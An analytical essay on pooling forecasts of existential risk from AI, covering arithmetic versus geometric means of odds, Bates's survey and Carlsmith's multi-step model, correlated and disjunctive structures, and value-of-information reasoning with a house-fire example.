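But which method does better depends heavily on where the forecasters start. Suppose two forecasters start at 50%, and one of them investigates and moves to 1% or 99%, with equal chances. The expected log loss is 0.12 for the geometric mean of odds and 0.31 for the mean. If they instead start at 1%, and the investigator moves to 50% about one time in 55 and otherwise to 0.1%, the expected log loss is 0.031 for the geometric mean of odds and 0.025 for the mean, so the mean does better. Much of the loss comes from the few occasions when the investigator finds a real danger, and the geometric mean gives that warning less weight.

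The same problem affects extremising. If two experts start at 1% and independent evidence moves both to 10%, the combined probability is 55%, so pushing their pooled 10% towards zero would be a mistake. Neyman and the computer scientist Tim Roughgarden proposed pushing away from the starting point instead of from 50%. Sevilla tried this on Metaculus questions with a starting point of 36%. The log loss fell to 0.340, the best result of any method in the test, but Sevilla knew the 36% only after the questions had resolved. For existential risk, nobody knows what the starting point should be.

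### Probabilities that don't add up

Mennen's best-known objection to the geometric mean of odds involves mutually exclusive events. Suppose exactly one of A, B and C will happen. One expert gives them probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%, another gives 25%, 50% and 25%, and a third gives 25%, 25% and 50%. The geometric mean of the odds for A is the cube root of 1 × 1/3 × 1/3, which converts to a probability of 32.5%, and B and C get the same. The three probabilities add up to 97.4%, when they should add up to 100%. The arithmetic mean gives each event 33.3%.

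A commenter replied that we can rescale the probabilities whenever we know the events exclude one another, which gives each event a probability of one third. Mennen answered that the probability of A would then depend on which other questions we had asked. It would be 32.5% if we had asked only about A and 33.3% if we had also asked about B and C, even though nobody had learned anything.

The effect can be much larger for a question about AI. Suppose Ana and Ben are forecasting whether a catastrophe will happen, and we also ask them how it might fail to happen.

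| Outcome | Ana | Ben | Mean | Normalised geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 10% | 50% | 30% | 31.7% |
| AGI arrives and is safe | 80% | 10% | 45% | 40.0% |
| AGI never arrives | 10% | 40% | 25% | 28.3% |

The geometric mean gave a 25% risk of catastrophe when the only alternative was "no catastrophe". Splitting that alternative in two raises the pooled risk to 31.7%, while the arithmetic mean stays at 30%. Such a split can never lower the pooled risk, because the geometric mean of two sums is at least as large as the sum of the separate geometric means. We could therefore raise the pooled risk by listing more safe outcomes, or lower it by listing more catastrophic ones.

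Pettigrew and Weisberg avoid the inconsistency by defining the geometric pool only for a particular list of outcomes. This makes the procedure legitimate, but anyone who reports the result as *the* probability of catastrophe has to explain why they chose that list.

### One extreme answer

Mennen also objected to the sensitivity that the trimming test showed in Bates's survey. One forecaster in a group of ten can move the mean by at most ten percentage points, but can move the average of the log odds by any amount.

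Sevilla's insider example assumes that the better-informed person gives the more extreme answer. Mennen pointed out that the reverse can be true. Suppose two experts forecast the next 20 flips of a coin. One gives every sequence the same probability, about one in a million, and the other gives one particular sequence 10%. The second expert claims to know something remarkable, even though 10% is less extreme than one in a million.

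A commenter defended the geometric mean with a lottery example. Nine people put the chance of winning with random numbers at 1 in 100 million, and the tenth puts it at 1 in 10. The mean is about 1 in 100, so a cheap ticket looks worth buying. Another commenter replied by applying the same numbers to whether we will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence within a year. Nine people look at the length of the sequence and say 1 in 100 million. The tenth looks up the sequence, finds it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19, and says 1 in 10.

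No formula that uses only the probabilities can get both cases right. Toby Ord, who co-wrote the Fermi paradox paper, gave an even starker example. Three players are each dealt one card from a jack, a queen and a king, and the highest card wins. The first two players look at their own cards, and each gives the third player a 50% chance of winning. Neither can be holding the king, so the third player is certain to win, but any average of the two forecasts is 50%.

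### Sevilla's boundary

After these objections, Sevilla kept the geometric mean of odds as a default but listed exceptions. The most important is for models with mutually exclusive assumptions. Suppose one model of when transformative AI will arrive assumes that it comes from systems like today's, and another assumes that it comes from emulating human brains. At most one of the assumptions is right, so the law of total probability applies and we should use the mean. The geometric mean of odds is for all-considered views, in which each person has already weighed the competing models. Sevilla advised excluding badly calibrated outliers or taking the median.

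Vasco Grilo asked Sevilla about a case in which he had fitted several probability distributions to the same data and got extinction risks that differed by many orders of magnitude. Sevilla thought the mean was more appropriate, because the result showed that the uncertainty was mostly about whether the true distribution had a fat tail, meaning that extreme disasters are far more common than the ordinary ones suggest. Sevilla thought the priority should be to rule that out, and would have reported the median as well. Grilo still preferred the median and suggested testing the methods on similar problems.

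If nine distributions give a risk of one in a million and a tenth gives 1%, the median is one in a million and the mean is about one in a thousand. One badly fitting distribution can't ruin the median, but the median also ignores the tenth distribution even if it fits the data as well as the others do. Giving that distribution even a 1% chance of being correct implies an overall risk of at least one in ten thousand. So the median is only safe if we have a reason to dismiss the tenth distribution, and in that case we should remove that distribution or give it less weight.

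Grilo also objected that the boundary is blurry, because models can be more or less exclusive and a person's judgement is itself a kind of model. Sevilla tentatively answered that the choice depends on how much the forecasters' information differs. That seems right, and it makes the reason for their disagreement important. Two researchers may put the risk from AI at 1% and 50% because they have read different experiments. Or they may have read the same experiments but disagree about whether alignment is an ordinary engineering problem or nearly impossible. In the second case, their estimates resemble the outputs of rival models, even though both researchers gave an all-things-considered view.

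### What AI researchers and language models answer

The choice between the mean and the geometric mean makes a threefold difference to the most recent comparison of survey answers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) compares answers from 1,321 AI researchers in a 2023 survey with answers from 241 language models. The question was how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power.

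| | AI researchers | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Number of answers | 1,321 | 241 |
| Median | 5% | 10.0% |
| Mean | 16.2% | 10.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 0% to 70% | 3.5% to 15.8% |

The geometric mean of odds is undefined for the researchers' answers, because they include both 0% and 100%. An analyst would have to replace these extreme answers, as Bates did. At least one researcher in twenty answered 0%. If exactly one in twenty did, replacing those answers with one in a million instead of 1% would lower the pooled odds by more than a third. Sevilla's advice for such data would probably lead an analyst to use the median.

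The median of 5% fairly describes a typical researcher's opinion, but it would be the same if everyone above 5% had answered 90%. The mean, 16.2%, is the right probability for someone who thinks that one of the 1,321 answers is correct and has no idea which. Few people are in exactly that position, because some respondents will have thought about the question much more than others. The gap between 5% and 16.2% comes from a minority with very high answers, and whether to listen to them depends on their reasons, which we can't learn from the numbers. The answers are also three years old.

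The language models agree so closely that their mean and median are almost equal, but their agreement is weak evidence about the risk. Kauk warns that the answers are not independent judgements and probably echo the training data, including published polls of experts. 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters. Adding the 241 models to the 1,321 researchers as if they were new experts would lower the mean from 16.2% to 15.3%, but it would mostly count some human opinions again. Extremising the models' answers would be even worse, because it assumes that each forecaster has a different piece of the evidence.

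### Whether synthetic estimates are forecasts

The argument for geometric pooling supports Bates's 1.6% only if the 5,000 synthetic estimates resemble expert opinions in the relevant sense, and they don't. An estimate that combines one person's view of alignment, a second person's view of containment and a third person's view of deliberate misuse is an opinion that probably nobody holds. When such an estimate comes out at one in a million, the simulation has drawn several low answers, and no expert has found evidence strong enough to justify that number.

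The arguments for the geometric mean all depend on each number being a person's forecast. An insider's extreme answer deserves weight because the insider knows something others don't. External Bayesianity describes what happens when experts update on shared evidence. The geometric mean's good track record on Metaculus comes from people who made forecasts and saw how they turned out.

Bates's survey does contain real forecasts of the overall risk, and their geometric mean of odds is 23.2%, more than fourteen times the 1.6%. Someone who accepts the case for geometric pooling should start from 23.2%.

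*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* also treats its synthetic estimates as possible worlds. It concludes that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%, which makes sense only if each estimate is a way the world might be. In that case exactly one of them is right, so the mean is also the right summary by Sevilla's boundary.

### Pooling the steps and then taking the mean

The FTX Foundation employee who proposed the coin games also suggested a way to use both averages, each where it is appropriate. We first combine the experts' answers to each step with a geometric mean. We then describe how uncertain we still are about each combined answer, and work out the resulting distribution over risk. Finally, we take the mean of that distribution as the probability to act on.

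In the commenter's example, three experts gave odds of 1 to 1,000, 1 to 100 and 1 to 10, so the pooled odds are 1 to 100. If we think that figure could typically be wrong by a factor of 2 in either direction, the mean risk is about 1.2%. If we think it could be wrong by a factor of 6.5, the typical distance between the experts and their average, the mean risk is about 4%. That is slightly above 3.4%, the mean of the three experts' probabilities.

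For Bates's survey, the proposal starts from the six pooled answers, which multiply to 18.7%. The table assumes that errors on the six steps are independent and that each step's log odds are normally distributed around the pooled answer.

| Typical error in the odds of each step | Expected risk |
|---|---|
| None | 18.7% |
| A factor of 1.4 | about 18% |
| A factor of 3 | about 15% |
| A factor of 10 | about 9% |

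The risk falls as the error grows because all six pooled answers are above 50%, which leaves more room for error below them than above. Even if we are as unsure as Bates thinks we should be, the hybrid method gives about 9%, close to the mean of the original simulation and far above 1.6%.

The hard part is deciding how large an error to assume. If each respondent's odds are typically wrong by a factor of 10 and their mistakes are independent, pooling 42 of them reduces the typical error to a factor of about 1.4, and the expected risk is about 18%. If they all make the same mistake, pooling doesn't reduce the error, and the expected risk is about 9%. Bates's respondents came from three online communities that read much of the same writing on AI, so they probably make many of the same mistakes.

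## What changes when steps are correlated or catastrophe has several routes

Bates's simulation shuffles the survey answers, so one simulated risk may combine an optimist's view of alignment with a pessimist's view of containment. Real respondents' answers are less mixed. Someone who expects aligning an AI to be easy may also expect containing one to be easy, and in that case shuffling changes the expected risk. When a commenter raised this, Bates called it the strongest argument against the method. The model also has only one route to catastrophe, through all six steps, and models with other structures can give very different answers from similar inputs.

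### Covariance

Carlsmith's multiplication already allows the steps to influence one another, because each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The problem here concerns our uncertainty about those probabilities. If we learned that one step was likelier than we had thought, should we also raise our estimate for the next one? If so, the mean of the product is no longer the product of the means. For two steps with uncertain probabilities p and q,

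mean(p × q) = mean(p) × mean(q) + covariance(p, q)

To find the covariance, we multiply p's difference from its mean by q's difference from its mean for each possible pair of values, then average the results. It is positive if p and q tend to be high or low together, and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low.

In the earlier example, two steps each had a probability of either 90% or 10%, with both values equally plausible. Each value is 40 percentage points from the mean of 50%, so the covariance between the two probabilities can be anything from −16 to +16 percentage points.

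| How the two steps are related | Possible risks | Mean | Geometric mean of odds | Geometric mean of probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 81%, 1% | 41% | 17.2% | 9% |
| Unrelated | 81%, 9%, 9%, 1% | 25% | 12.5% | 9% |
| Always opposite | 9%, 9% | 9% | 9% | 9% |

Correlation between the steps doesn't change the geometric mean of the probabilities. That mean depends only on the average logarithm of the product, which equals the sum of the steps' average logarithms however we pair the values. An analyst who used it would see no effect from a correlation that raises the expected risk from 9% to 41%.

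### Whole respondents and shuffled answers

A commenter on *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* illustrated the problem with two people whose opinions we trust equally. One answers 10% to all six questions, which implies an overall risk of one in a million, and the other answers 99%, which implies 94%.

| | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's answers kept together | 47% | 0.4% |
| Answers shuffled | 2.6% | 0.1% |

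If we think these two people are equally likely to be right, we give half our weight to a risk of 94%, so the total can't fall below 47%, however low the first person's estimate is. Bates's instinct was that 0.4% summarised them better, because the mean is almost the same whether the first person says one in a million or 1%. Shuffling gives 2.6% because it assumes that the first person could be right about alignment while the second is right about containment, and likewise for all 64 combinations. Only one combination has 99% at every step, and it accounts for more than half of the 2.6%.

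Bates made the same comparison for the survey after a commenter pointed out that the two methods should give the same distribution if people's answers to different questions were unrelated.

| | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-respondent estimates (answers kept together) | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Synthetic estimates (answers shuffled) | 9.6% | 1.6% |

Unanswered questions make the comparison slightly inexact, but they can't explain a gap this large. Nearly half of the 17.3% comes from covariance between one person's answers. Bates thought that shuffling might be lowering the result by about 50%, and that this was not a serious problem when the inputs are uncertain by a factor of ten. That is a fair defence of the claim that low-risk worlds are common, but it is less reassuring about the expected risk. The synthetic estimates suggest lowering the Future Fund's starting figure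 of 15% by a third, while the whole-respondent estimates suggest raising it slightly.

The lowest answers are clustered in the same way. Ten people gave all 19 answers below 10%, and three of them gave at least three each. If the 19 answers had been spread at random among the 42 respondents, we would expect about 16 people to have given at least one, and probably nobody to have given three. Bates also tabulated the correlations between questions and found more than chance would produce, mostly involving the alignment question.

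### Common causes or common moods

Whether we should shuffle the answers depends on why they are correlated. The steps may have common causes. For example, if AI turns out to be more revolutionary than we expect, the incentives to build it will be stronger, people will be keener to let it do important things, and it will be harder to stop. A respondent who expects this will give high answers at every step, and shuffling discards this real correlation between the steps.

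Alternatively, some people may be gloomy or cheerful about everything. One mood then influences all six of their answers, which contain less information than they seem to. A commenter suggested that shuffling helps if it removes errors of reasoning like this and does harm if it removes a real connection. Bates saw some sign of general optimism in the survey, but knew of no strong theoretical case that particular steps are correlated, and kept the assumption that they aren't.

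The third step is that nobody deliberately gives an AGI a catastrophic task. People who are optimistic about human nature will give this a high probability, which raises their estimate of the risk of losing control, so this question should work against the others. The 17.3% is still higher than the shuffled mean.

Even if moods explain the whole correlation, the case for shuffling is weaker than it looks, because averaging cancels out people's moods only if the optimists and the pessimists are wrong by similar amounts, and we don't know that they are. If the optimists are closer to the truth, most of the steps are less likely than the average answer, and if the pessimists are closer, most are more likely. Either way, we would be wrong about several steps in the same direction, so our uncertainty about them is correlated even if nothing in the world connects them.

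Whole-respondent estimates preserve this correlation but probably exaggerate it, because they treat each person as either right or wrong about everything. A reasonable reader of the survey might therefore put the expected risk between 9.7% and 17.3%. Neither explanation of the correlation brings the expected risk close to 1.6%.

### Drawing every input from one expert

Risk modellers have faced the same choice in work on cyberattacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a method developed at SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. Experts give a best guess and a plausible range for each input, such as the probability that an attacker completes a particular step, and the modellers fit distributions to each expert's answers. Each run of the simulation picks one expert at random, draws every input from that expert's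 distributions, and calculates the risk.

Murray and colleagues draw from one expert at a time to capture the full uncertainty when an expert's estimates are correlated. An expert who thinks AI helps attackers a lot will probably give high figures for several inputs. Mixing that expert's answers with a sceptic's would make extreme results rarer and, in a model that multiplies its inputs, would lower the mean. When each draw uses a single expert, the expected risk is the average of the experts' own expected risks, so the two people who answered 10% and 99% would yield 47%. Unlike Bates's survey, the method also records how unsure each expert is.

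*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of attack. Nine cybersecurity experts supplied the estimates for one kind, and language models stood in for experts on the other eight. Each estimate assumes that AI can solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty. This removes some of the correlation between steps, because the AI's ability is one reason an attacker who succeeds at one step is likely to succeed at the next.

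Murray and colleagues' model leaves out some correlation. Expected damage depends on both the number of attackers and their chance of success, and they acknowledge that a higher chance of success should attract more attackers, an effect they don't measure. By the covariance formula, this omission makes the estimate too low. They also intend the method for loss of control, but have tested it most extensively on cyberattacks, where they have at least some records of past incidents.

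### Several routes to the same harm

The cyberattack models combine steps in more than one way. An attacker may need to get into a network and also run malicious code there, so those probabilities multiply. But there may be two ways in, such as tricking an employee or exploiting a flaw in the software, and either is enough. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − P(route 1)) × (1 − P(route 2)) × …

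A model is disjunctive if any one of several routes is enough for catastrophe. Three independent routes with a 10% chance each give a total of 27.1%. Adding another route raises the total, whereas adding a step to a conjunctive model lowers it or leaves it unchanged.

We can reverse Bates's kind of model to see how much depends on this. Suppose that humanity survives only if six safeguards all hold, and that every probability between 10% and 90% is equally plausible for each one. The numbers are the same as in a conjunctive model with six steps in that range, but now they multiply to give the chance of survival. The mean chance of survival is 1.6%, so the expected risk is 98.4%. The geometric mean of odds gives a 0.7% chance of survival and a 99.3% chance of catastrophe.

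The same statistic that made the risk look smaller now makes it look larger, and so do the arguments that went with it. In the upside-down model, most of the possible worlds are more dangerous than the mean, and one unreliable safeguard is enough to doom us however good the others are. One could argue from this model that uncertainty about the safeguards shows we probably live in a very high-risk world, and that conclusion would follow as surely as Bates's does from Carlsmith's model.

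Correlation has opposite effects on the expected risk in the two models. Suppose all six steps, or all six safeguards, have the same unknown probability, which is still equally likely to be anything from 10% to 90%.

| | Six unrelated probabilities | One shared probability |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe requires six steps | 1.6% | 8.5% |
| Survival requires six safeguards | 98.4% | 91.5% |

In both rows, correlation makes it more likely that all six things happen together, which means catastrophe in the first row and survival in the second. The same independence assumption that gives a low risk when catastrophe requires a long chain of events gives near-certain catastrophe when survival requires one.

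### The charge that chains bias the estimate

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who reviewed Carlsmith's report, objected that its structure makes catastrophe depend on six things going wrong in a row. He thought it more accurate to treat catastrophe as the default and ask how many things have to go right to avoid it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the same institute, had already named a more general problem, the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone divides an event into many stages, gives each a modest-looking probability, and multiplies them to get a tiny number. The result is too low if they make either of the mistakes that worried Carlsmith, or if there are other routes to the event.

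Estimating each step without supposing that the earlier ones have happened can make the product far too low. For example, if six steps share one unknown probability that is equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 100%, the first step has a 50% chance. Each step that happens is evidence that the shared probability is high, so the chance rises to two thirds for the second step, three quarters for the third, and so on up to six sevenths for the sixth. The product is one in seven, or 14.3%. Someone who answers 50% for every step gets 1.6%. Real steps don't share a single probability, but a person who is unsure about the whole subject should still find later steps more likely after supposing that the earlier ones have happened.

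A commenter made this criticism of Bates's survey, arguing that many respondents probably gave answers near 50% because anything else felt overconfident, or failed to condition on the earlier steps as instructed. A careful author might avoid these mistakes, but a survey of many people will include some who don't. The commenter strongly suspected that the same survey with a disjunctive model would have given a much higher risk, and thought that figure would be just as untrustworthy.

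The survey contains some evidence for this. When Bates asked respondents directly for the overall risk, the geometric mean of odds was 23.2%. When each respondent's answers to the six steps are multiplied together, the geometric mean of odds of the products is 2.3%. So some people's answers to the steps imply a far lower risk than their direct answers. Part of the gap may have other causes. Bates replaced answers of 0% with 1%, which limits how low the direct answers go, but a product of several low answers can be far below 1%. Some respondents' direct answers may also include routes that the six steps leave out.

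The survey can't show which set of answers is wrong. Bates believed that people overestimate the chance of a long chain because they don't appreciate how quickly a product of probabilities shrinks. The critics believe that people underestimate the probability of the later links. Both views are plausible.

Bates was puzzled by the terms "conjunctive" and "disjunctive", which health economists don't use. They judge a model by how well it matches reality, and a sensible model multiplies some probabilities and adds others. Bates argued that if the only published model is too conjunctive, its critics should publish a better one instead of complaining that such models are biased. Bates also noted that low-risk worlds would still be common in a model with some alternative routes, as long as it had several uncertain steps in a row.

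The demand for a rival model is reasonable, because an unwritten model is hard to check. But it doesn't justify the 1.6%, because the lack of a rival is little evidence that the published model is right, and Carlsmith himself thought that his model left some routes out. In the discussion, Bates agreed that the general risk of something bad happening because of AI was "substantially higher than 1.6%" and corrected two passages to make clear that they concerned only loss of control. But Bates suspected that a fuller model might lower even the risk of loss of control, for example if it made deliberate misuse more likely to come first.

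### Two changes to Bates's model

In the first essay's four-step version, Bates merged steps that might not be separate. Deploying an AGI for any real task might give it access to high-impact inputs, and permanent disempowerment might always be an existential catastrophe. Merging the steps barely changed the geometric mean of odds, which Bates took as evidence that correlation between steps would not change the main conclusion.

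The test is weaker than it seems. Merging two steps means multiplying one respondent's answers to both, so the four-step model is partway between synthetic and whole-respondent estimates. Merging all six steps would give the whole-respondent figures reported above, 17.3% and 2.3%. The geometric mean is also the wrong measure for this test, since correlation affects it much less than it affects the mean.

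Bates's second essay, an entry in Open Philanthropy's 2023 contest, made a bigger change. Carlsmith's model estimates the probability that AI gets through all the steps to catastrophe. Bates argued that we should instead estimate the probability that it does so before something else prevents it. If researchers solve alignment before a misaligned AI can take over, or if a pandemic or a nuclear war destroys civilisation before then, the AI can no longer cause the catastrophe.

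In the new model, therefore, any of three events could come first: a catastrophe unrelated to loss of control, a catastrophe caused by an out-of-control AI, or a solution to alignment. Bates ran the simulation thousands of times, drawing the dates from the survey. The risk of an out-of-control AI catastrophe fell by about a third, from 9.8% to 6.7%.

Both figures are expected risks. Bates fixed the probability of each step at its mean to show that the change came from the structure of the model and not from a sampling technique. The starting figure is therefore close to the 9.74% in the first essay. The second essay's result is a reduction in that expected risk, whereas the earlier fall to 1.6% came from switching averages.

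The respondents' median date for catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, depending on how Bates asked, and their median date for solving alignment was 2060. If we use only the medians, alignment always comes a few years too late. But suppose that catastrophe is due in either 2045 or 2065 and alignment in either 2050 or 2070, with all four combinations equally likely. Alignment then comes first in one case out of four. The order of two events isn't a product of their dates, so replacing the dates with their averages gives the wrong answer. We have to average the outcomes across the possible combinations of dates instead.

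The size of the reduction depends on several simplifications. Bates treated alignment as a single discovery that removes the whole risk, and conceded that this was probably a poor model. Adding competitors to a race also can't make the AI more likely to win, so doing so could not have raised the risk estimate. Bates presented the essay as a demonstration that structure matters, not as a final estimate, and argued that researchers had spent far too much effort refining the inputs to a model whose structure few had questioned.

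### Survival stories

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, instead build their model from the ways humanity might survive. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful (a technical plateau), or humanity might ban the research (a cultural plateau). If powerful AI arrives, its goals might keep it from destroying us (alignment), or we might be able to detect and disable any system that would (oversight).

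*AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, a commentary on the paper, praises it for reversing the usual reasoning by assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then looking for ways out. This puts the burden of proof on the optimists, but the probability of doom is still a product, because any one of the four layers is enough to save us and catastrophe requires all four to fail. In the upside-down model with six safeguards, by contrast, every safeguard has to hold for us to survive.

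Cappelen and colleagues calculate the probability of doom for five imaginary people. Each percentage is the chance that a layer saves us if the layers to its left have failed.

| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Probability of doom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
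| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

They also describe a hesitant pessimist who gives each of the four layers a 5% to 25% chance of holding, and report a probability of doom of roughly 24% to 81%. The lower end should be 32%, since 0.75⁴ is 0.316.

The pessimist's probability of doom is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, although they differ by only a factor of nine on each layer. With equal weight on the five people, the mean is 28.3% and the geometric mean of odds is 7.4%. Without the strong optimist, the two averages would be 35.3% and 29.8%, so the strong optimist accounts for most of the gap. Shuffling the five people's answers within each layer would roughly halve the mean, to 13.5%, because the pessimist and the strong optimist each lean the same way on every layer. The five people are invented, so none of these averages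 is an estimate of the risk, but the averages behave just like those of Bates's survey.

Cappelen and colleagues reject the strong optimist's numbers and conclude that the risk is at least about 5%. For the risk to be below 5%, even someone who is 80% sure that AI will never become extremely powerful has to be more than 75% sure that alignment or oversight will work. Their figures aren't directly comparable with Carlsmith's, because theirs cover the next few thousand years and his cover the period to 2070.

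The long period also makes one of the layers disjunctive, because oversight has to keep working for as long as dangerous systems exist, and a failure at any time could be disastrous. Cappelen and colleagues argue that small risks will accumulate because every safety technique depends on something fallible and new abilities will sometimes outpace existing protections. If oversight had a 0.1% chance of failing disastrously each year, independently of other years, the chance of at least one failure would be 63% over 1,000 years and 95% over 3,000. A model can therefore be conjunctive as a whole but disjunctive within a step, which a single figure for that step doesn't show.

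### Indifference between layers

In a commentary on this model, Grossi argues that because of how the layers are related, someone with no reason to favour any outcome should put the probability of doom above the natural first guess of 6.25%. That guess, which matches the moderate optimist's estimate, gives each layer an independent 50% chance of failing. If the layers instead share one unknown probability of failure, which could equally well be anything from 0% to 100%, the chance that all four fail is 20%. Dividing our belief equally between the four survival stories and doom also gives 20%, and dividing it equally between survival and doom gives 50%.

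So complete ignorance doesn't determine a number until we decide what we are ignorant about. All three figures are means, and they differ because their weights differ. This is a more serious difficulty for the mean than its sensitivity to high values, because switching to a geometric mean, which also needs weights, wouldn't avoid it.

Grossi adds that option uncertainty and state-space uncertainty affect any such estimate. In decision theory, option uncertainty usually means not knowing what an action would lead to even if we knew the state of the world. State-space uncertainty means not knowing whether our list of possible states is complete, which is close to structural uncertainty. Cappelen and colleagues mention that the model could include a layer for other survival stories. This would lower the estimated risk, just as adding an overlooked route to catastrophe would raise Carlsmith's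 estimate.

### Combining rival models

Bates's critic suggested dealing with several structures by writing down several models and deciding how much weight each deserves, perhaps by surveying people on how good each one is. The overall risk is then the weighted mean of the risks under each model.

This is the law of total probability again, with models in place of worlds. It applies if at most one of the models describes the situation correctly, and in that case even Sevilla recommends the mean.

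Suppose we give 95% weight to the model with six steps and 5% to the one with six safeguards, with every probability equally likely to be anywhere from 10% to 90%. The weighted mean is 6.4%, and the weighted geometric mean of odds is 2.3%. The second figure can't be our probability of catastrophe, because we think there is a 5% chance that the safeguards model is right, and catastrophe is almost certain under that model.

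When one model includes several routes to catastrophe, we should calculate the chance that at least one of them leads to it, rather than a weighted mean of their probabilities. Loss of control and deliberate misuse, for example, are dangers in the same world, not competing theories, so averaging them would make the total smaller than the larger of the two. Models should be averaged only if they describe the same event over the same period. Averaging Carlsmith's 5% by 2070 with a figure for the next few thousand years would not estimate the risk over either period.

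Setting the weights is the hard part. A survey can record how plausible people find each model, but the best-known models are likely to have the most persuasive write-ups, and nobody has written down some of the possible models. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) observes that researchers still disagree about both the structure of the scenarios and the values of the main inputs, and that they usually express their uncertainty by telling several stories instead of assigning probabilities. An analyst therefore has to reserve some weight for the unwritten models and guess the risk under those too.

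Even a small weight reserved for another model can matter more than the questions that have occupied most of the debate. Suppose we give 45% weight each to Bates's original model, at 9.8%, and the race model, at 6.7%, and the last 10% to a model like Soares's, in which catastrophe is the default. If we put the risk under that third model at 90%, the overall risk would be 16.4%, and more than half of it would come from the third model.

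## Which number should guide decisions

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* recommends that funders prepare at least two strategies, one for a high-risk world and one for a low-risk world, and spend far more on finding out which one we live in. This advice does not depend on 1.6% or any other average. In a high-risk world, humanity might give up much of the economic benefit of AGI to stay in control of it. In a low-risk world, we might treat AGI as we treat natural pandemics. Bates described that approach as mostly trusting countries not to take stupid risks, then committing enormous resources if an outbreak begins.

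Whether the mean is enough to guide a decision depends on what we can do about the risk. For some choices it is, but for others, two distributions with the same mean can call for different actions.

### An action that works equally well in every world

Suppose a catastrophe would cost L, and a safety programme with a price of C would remove a fraction f of the risk, however large the risk is. In a world with risk p, the expected loss is pL without the programme and (1 − f)pL + C with it. Both expressions are linear in p, so averaging them over all the possible worlds just replaces p with the mean, m. The programme is worth buying if

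C < f × m × L

If the loss is 1 million and the programme removes a tenth of the risk, a funder who uses Bates's mean of 9.65% should pay up to 9,650. A funder who uses 1.6% would pay at most 1,600, and so would reject the programme at any price between 1,600 and 9,650. If 5,000 planets each had one of the simulated risks, the programme would save about 48 of them, but the second funder would expect it to save eight.

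The shape of the distribution doesn't affect this choice. If the programme removes a fixed number of percentage points in every world, even the mean doesn't matter, because lowering a 2% risk by one point does as much good as lowering a 50% risk by one point.

Bates argued that the level of risk hardly matters for spending at present, because many cheap ways to reduce it would be worth the money whether the risk is 1%, 10% or 100%. In the example, any programme that costs less than 1,600 passes the test with either average. But the sixfold difference matters for expensive programmes, and for a funder with a limited budget who is comparing AI with other causes.

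### Finding out before choosing

Bates used house fires to explain why the distribution matters. An estate agent warns a buyer that houses in a neighbourhood have about a 10% chance of catching fire each year because of bad wiring. A builder then explains that the houses wired by one man have a 50% chance, and the others about 1%. The buyer's house therefore has a risk of either 50% or about 1%, not 10%, and Bates thought the buyer should immediately find out which.

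We can calculate what that information is worth. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the risk is 1% and a 20% chance that it is 50%. A fire costs 100, and rewiring costs 10 and removes the risk. We are planning for a single year.

The mean risk is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 50% = 10.8%, so doing nothing has an expected cost of 10.8, slightly more than the 10 it costs to rewire. The geometric mean of odds gives a risk of 2.5%. A buyer who used it would put the expected cost of doing nothing at 2.5 and mistakenly leave the wiring alone.

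If we first learn who did the wiring, we will rewire only a Smith house. The expected cost is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8, so we should be willing to pay up to 10 − 2.8 = 7.2 to learn the electrician's name. This is the value of information, and we need the whole distribution to calculate it. If every house had a risk of exactly 10.8%, the mean would be the same but the name would be worth nothing.

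The value also depends on the price of acting.

| Cost of rewiring | Best choice without the name | Expected cost | Expected cost if we learn the name first | Value of the name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Rewire | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 10 | Rewire | 10 | 2.8 | 7.2 |
| 30 | Do nothing | 10.8 | 6.8 | 4.0 |
| 60 | Do nothing | 10.8 | 10.8 | 0 |

Information has value only if it could change what we do. When rewiring costs 0.5, we should do it in any house, and when it costs 60, we shouldn't do it even in a Smith house.

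Imperfect information is worth less than perfect information. An inspector who identifies the electrician correctly nine times in ten, whichever electrician it was, would reduce the expected cost to 4.3, so the inspection would be worth 5.7.

The same example shows a weakness in Bates's advice to plan for two worlds instead of one middling risk. Suppose we can also buy sprinklers, which cost 3 and halve the damage from any fire.

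| Choice | Known 1% risk | Known 50% risk | Builder unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 | 50 | 10.8 |
| Sprinklers | 3.5 | 28 | 8.4 |
| Rewire | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Sprinklers are the best choice for someone who doesn't know which kind of house they have, even though each kind has a better option. Bates's comparison with the 1.97-legged trousers fails here because a compromise can be right while we are uncertain, even if it would be wrong whichever world we knew we were in. Separate plans for each world help only if we learn which world we are in soon enough to use the right plan.

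Bates thought finding out could be worth trillions of dollars, because we might not need to build expensive defences against AGI. That is the right kind of calculation if we would otherwise build them. In the house example, when rewiring costs 10, the information is worth 7.2, all of it from avoiding unnecessary work. When rewiring costs 30, we wouldn't do it without the information, which is worth 4.0 only because we might discover that we own a Smith house. If governments wouldn't otherwise build the defences, research on AI risk is valuable mainly because it might show that they should.

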